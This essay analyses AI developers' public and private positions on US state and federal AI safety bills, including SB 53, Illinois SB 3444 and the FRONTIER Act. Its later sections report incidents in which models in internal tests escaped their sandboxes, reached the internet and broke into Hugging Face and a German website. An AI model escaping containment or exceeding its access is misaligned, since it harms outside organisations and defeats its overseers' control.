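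Economists have a more cynical theory that companies do want regulation, because it hurts their competitors. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example by using licences to keep newcomers out. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules tend to need two kinds of supporter, which he named after the groups that favoured banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted it because they could keep selling when the legal shops closed. In AI, safety groups would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. This theory predicts that a developer will support duties it can meet more cheaply than its rivals can, and won't want exemptions for small companies.

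A company might also be willing to accept a duty only if its competitors have to accept it too. Suppose two developers each decide whether to delay a new model for two months of safety tests. If both test, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 1. If only one tests, it loses customers and earns 0, while the other earns 4. Each does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 1, though both would rather test and earn 3. With a fine of 2 for skipping, a developer that skips earns 2 if the other tests and −1 if it doesn't, so both test.

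A developer in that position can sincerely ask for a law while refusing to act alone. It should support any bill that binds its main competitors. State frontier laws mostly do, since they cover every large developer that does business in the state. In his August 2025 letter to Newsom, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened American ones. But a Chinese company operating at home could ignore a federal law just as easily. His argument therefore supports an international agreement, or no rules, better than it supports waiting for Congress.

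Companies usually say that they want a law but disagree with the design of the particular bill. If that is the reason, their objections should concern specific clauses, stay much the same from one bill to the next, and disappear when legislators fix those clauses. A company's position also shouldn't change unless the bill's text does.

Finally, companies may be responding to public pressure or to accidents involving their own models. If so, their positions should change after a scandal, an incident or a lost vote, even if the bill has not. Those positions might change back once people stop paying attention.

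### Positions on six measures

The table covers public positions through early December 2026. "None known" means that the company has no known public position of its own, not that it is neutral.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Opposed, August 2024 | Support if amended, July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, August 2024 | Oppose unless amended, summer 2024 | "Concerns", summer 2024; later opposed | Musk backed it, August 2024 |
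| Moratorium on state laws (Senate removed it July 2025) | Reported to favour a ban, August 2025 | Amodei opposed it, June 2025 | Reported to favour a ban, August 2025 | Reported to favour a ban, August 2025 | None known |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Asked for another way to comply, August 2025; asked to strengthen it, August 2026 | Endorsed, September 2025 | None known | Welcomed it after the legislature passed it, September 2025 | None known |
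| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Said in September 2026 that it had supported the act | No official position in June 2025, when a co-founder criticised it | None known | None known | None known |
| SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Endorsed, May 2026 | Backed, April 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | None known; praised parts of the earlier draft, July 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known |

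Fourteen of the 30 entries are "none known", and 12 of those are for Google, Meta and xAI. These companies may have taken no public position because their calls for regulation don't commit them to anything, or because they leave it to their trade associations to take positions on bills. Groups that represent Google and Meta opposed the RAISE Act, for example. The moratorium entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta have the weakest evidence in the table because they rest on second-hand reports, made after the Senate had removed the ban and before House Republicans revived it.

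The Future of Life Institute's list of company positions, described earlier, is one of the indicators in its AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices. A list like this can show which companies opposed which laws, but not whether a company had already asked for the duties in a law it opposed. It also favours companies that make public statements, so a developer that endorses a bill in public and asks for weaker wording in private would look better than one that does neither. A study that compared each company's calls for regulation with its lobbying on the same duties would be much more useful, but none appears to exist.

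The six measures are also a poor sample. Bills usually become famous because people fight over them, so the table probably exaggerates how often companies resist. It leaves out bills that a company and a legislator quietly agreed on. But it also leaves out bills that lobbyists stopped before anyone outside the legislature had heard of them, and including those would make the companies look worse.

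A company's private lobbying may show more or less support for a bill than its public statements do. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the Washington Examiner reported on 15 September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. If so, the company was doing more for the bill in private than in public. In July, Lehane also wrote that many provisions of the sponsors' earlier draft were "thoughtful and worthy of support". The report and his remark make OpenAI's failure to endorse the bill look less like opposition, but neither shows whether the company supports the emergency power to suspend a model.

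### SB 53 as a test of the design explanation

Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, removed much of what opponents had criticised in his first, SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the expert group Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 recommended policies that mostly resembled those he had just rejected, but did not seriously discuss legal liability. SB 53 then focused on transparency and dropped the earlier bill's liability for catastrophic harm.

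If the companies had objected mainly to liability, most of their opposition should have ended there. The opposition did become quieter, with complaints made mostly in Wiener's office, but Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that the industry kept lobbying and that its complaints "shifted to match the updated bill".

New objections don't prove bad faith, because a new bill can have new faults. Still, a company that really objected to liability would normally acknowledge its removal. Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53, as the design explanation predicts. OpenAI's stated objection in 2024 was to the choice of legislature, so removing liability did not address it.

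### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected it from lawsuits over catastrophes. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill on 4 February, and PPC Land describes the liability shield as its central provision.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer that had published its safety and transparency reports would not be liable for such a harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

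Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. A developer that was merely careless, perhaps because it skipped a test that most of its competitors ran, would therefore have owed the victims nothing. Under SB 1047, the same developer would have failed its duty of reasonable care. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the Illinois bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said it set "the bar very low", because the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

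OpenAI told reporters that it liked the bill's focus on serious harm from the most advanced systems. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favour and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill addressed that worry because it would have become inactive if Congress passed an overlapping law, and it accepted some federal agreements as compliance, much as Lehane had asked California to do in 2025.

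But if OpenAI had wanted only those clauses, it could have asked Cunningham to remove the shield, and it does not appear to have done so. Its support is also hard to reconcile with Altman's written warning to the Senate in 2023 about lax liability rules.

Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI's approach to legislation had a more immediate motive, which was lawsuits from families whose relatives had died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more worried about liability in general, but the liability shield would not have helped it in those cases, since each concerned far fewer than 100 people.

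Anthropic opposed SB 3444, even though the bill's liability shield would have protected it too. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead backed SB 3261, which became SB 315. Anthropic may have enjoyed embarrassing its rival OpenAI, but it could have done that and still gained the liability protection by criticising OpenAI while letting SB 3444 pass.

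OpenAI changed its position within about a month. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published written testimony from May in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it helped to coordinate safety rules, and that some people had taken OpenAI's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. The explanation is weak because the bill was built around the safe harbor, and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

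In the same testimony, OpenAI, like Anthropic, endorsed SB 315. According to Transformer, this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed outside audits in a state bill. The legislature had not yet passed SB 315, so OpenAI's support could still affect the outcome, and cheap talk doesn't explain that support well.

The design explanation doesn't work either, because the clause Niedermeyer disavowed had been in SB 3444 when she testified for it. The reaction to the bill had changed by the time she disavowed the clause. Charlie Bullock had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and Anthropic had publicly opposed it. In the week of the testimony, OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC that its president funds, and Transformer noted two new polls showing overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing.

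Transformer offered two explanations, that OpenAI had come to take the stakes more seriously or that Lehane was "simply reading the room". The second fits the timing better. OpenAI may also have decided that some regulation was coming whatever it did, which would give it good reason to help write the law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year in which opponents of regulation disrupted executive orders, pushed for sweeping preemption and tried to stall a federal framework, but these efforts did not stop Illinois.

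### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had tried to weaken a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted three additions:

- The law would apply to frontier models while developers were still training or evaluating them.
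- Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

These additions closely match what had just happened to OpenAI. On 21 July, the company disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Politico reported that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, so OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

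OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 was specific enough to be useful, since it would have covered an unreleased model in the middle of a test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced two days after the disclosure, would probably have missed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A company interested only in appearances could have endorsed this weaker federal bill.

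The proposal counted an incident only if it threatened an outside organisation, so a model's attempt to deceive its own developer might not have qualified. It also left legislators only ten days to act, because California's legislative session ended on 31 August.

OpenAI was also giving up little, because by August it had already accepted much of the cost that the law would impose on its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

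Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Anthropic proposed stronger reporting rules to Newsom in October, but Meta has no known position on changing SB 53, so an incident doesn't automatically change a company's policy. OpenAI's breach received much more coverage, which suggests that publicity mattered as well as the incident.

### Four endorsements in September

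In his 9 September call for national rules, Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Only one of them put significant duties on OpenAI.

| Bill | Main effect | Who has the main duties | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Creates a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks | The state and the assessors | Signed 9 September |
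| AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence | Auditors | Signed 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot operators, including OpenAI | Signed 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Makes suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders under federal standards | DNA suppliers and equipment makers | Pending on 9 September |

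Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Newsom signed the first two bills on the day of the announcement. An endorsement made that late has almost no effect on whether a bill becomes law, as the cheap-talk explanation predicts.

SB 813 and AB 1405 are valuable laws. The governor's office described them as the country's first standards for outside audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither appears to require frontier developers to hire an assessor. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to impose that requirement.

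SB 1119 is better evidence. OpenAI's letter of 28 August, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), told Newsom that the company "strongly supports" the bill. He signed the bill nearly two weeks later, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. It was the only one of the four bills that clearly regulated OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI backed it before the September announcement. But the bill protects children who use chatbots, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of whether it would accept duties on catastrophic risk.

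Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". The claim leaves out his August 2025 letter asking Newsom for another way to comply. OpenAI supports the law now, but it began to do so strongly only after the law was in force. Someone who read only the September post would think OpenAI had always supported it.

### Capabilities, the breach or an advantage over rivals

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and was supporting them now "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He did not say which bills he meant. The explanation fits the DNA screening bill, since more capable models could give more help to someone designing a pathogen, and the two bills on assessors, since more capable models are harder to check. It doesn't explain OpenAI's support for the children's safety bill, which the company had said built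 on its existing work to protect teenagers.

Neither the jump in capabilities nor the breach fully explains OpenAI's change in position. OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois in May and published its federal blueprint in June, so it had begun to accept binding rules before the breach. But as late as 15 July, Lehane was warning states about "policy creep" and asking them to keep to three core duties. On 21 August OpenAI asked California for duties beyond those three, and on 9 September Lehane wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

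OpenAI disclosed the breach six days after the July warning, and in August it also said that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. The breach and the jump in capabilities are hard to separate as explanations for the August request, because they came close together and because a model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is evidence of capability as well as of a security failure. The request still points to the breach, since OpenAI asked for monitoring of almost exactly the conduct that had embarrassed it. Citing "a jump in capabilities" is accurate but incomplete, and it is more flattering to OpenAI than saying that its models hacked another company.

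OpenAI's behaviour in September also weakens its account. Lehane asked for a rule requiring developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had broken through. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring, and that company officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI may have told the website's owner privately, but if it didn't, it was asking for a law to require something it could already have done.

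The worry about falling behind competitors is a weak excuse for that silence, since one email would hardly have delayed OpenAI's research. It is a better reason for wanting everyone to monitor models during training, which is expensive. Lehane also proposed that the leading labs start building shared standards without waiting for government, and wanted international rules on when development should slow or stop. These positions fit a company that will accept restraint if its competitors do.

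Others think OpenAI wants rules to protect its lead. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed changes to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would find the staff and technology harder to afford. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

Kimura's argument depends on the rules applying to small companies. A company trying to keep newcomers out would want that, but OpenAI has asked for nearly the opposite. SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts small companies from the law's heaviest duties, and OpenAI has not asked to lower it. In August 2025 it asked California to exempt smaller developers from duties that larger ones could bear more easily. In September 2026 Lehane wanted frontier rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable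 systems. He also argued that safety rules should not become a way to restrict open-weight models, many of which compete with OpenAI on price.

The rules could still help OpenAI against companies its own size. If xAI or Meta spends less on monitoring than OpenAI, a legal requirement would raise their costs more than OpenAI's. But a sincere company would also want its competitors to meet the same standard, so the request alone doesn't show whether OpenAI is sincere or seeking an advantage. A rule written around a method that only OpenAI uses would suggest self-interest, but the public description of its proposal contains no such rule.

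Amuse on X sees a subtler danger in the FRONTIER Act. If only three firms qualified to assess models and every appointment took nine months, the shortage would act as a ban on any developer that couldn't get an appointment. The commentary concedes that only the very largest developers would need licensed verifiers, so the shortage would affect only them. The annual compliance audit is a more realistic obstacle for newcomers, since a well-funded one could reach its lower thresholds long before it made a profit. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, to check every year whether there were enough assessors and whether new ones could enter the market.
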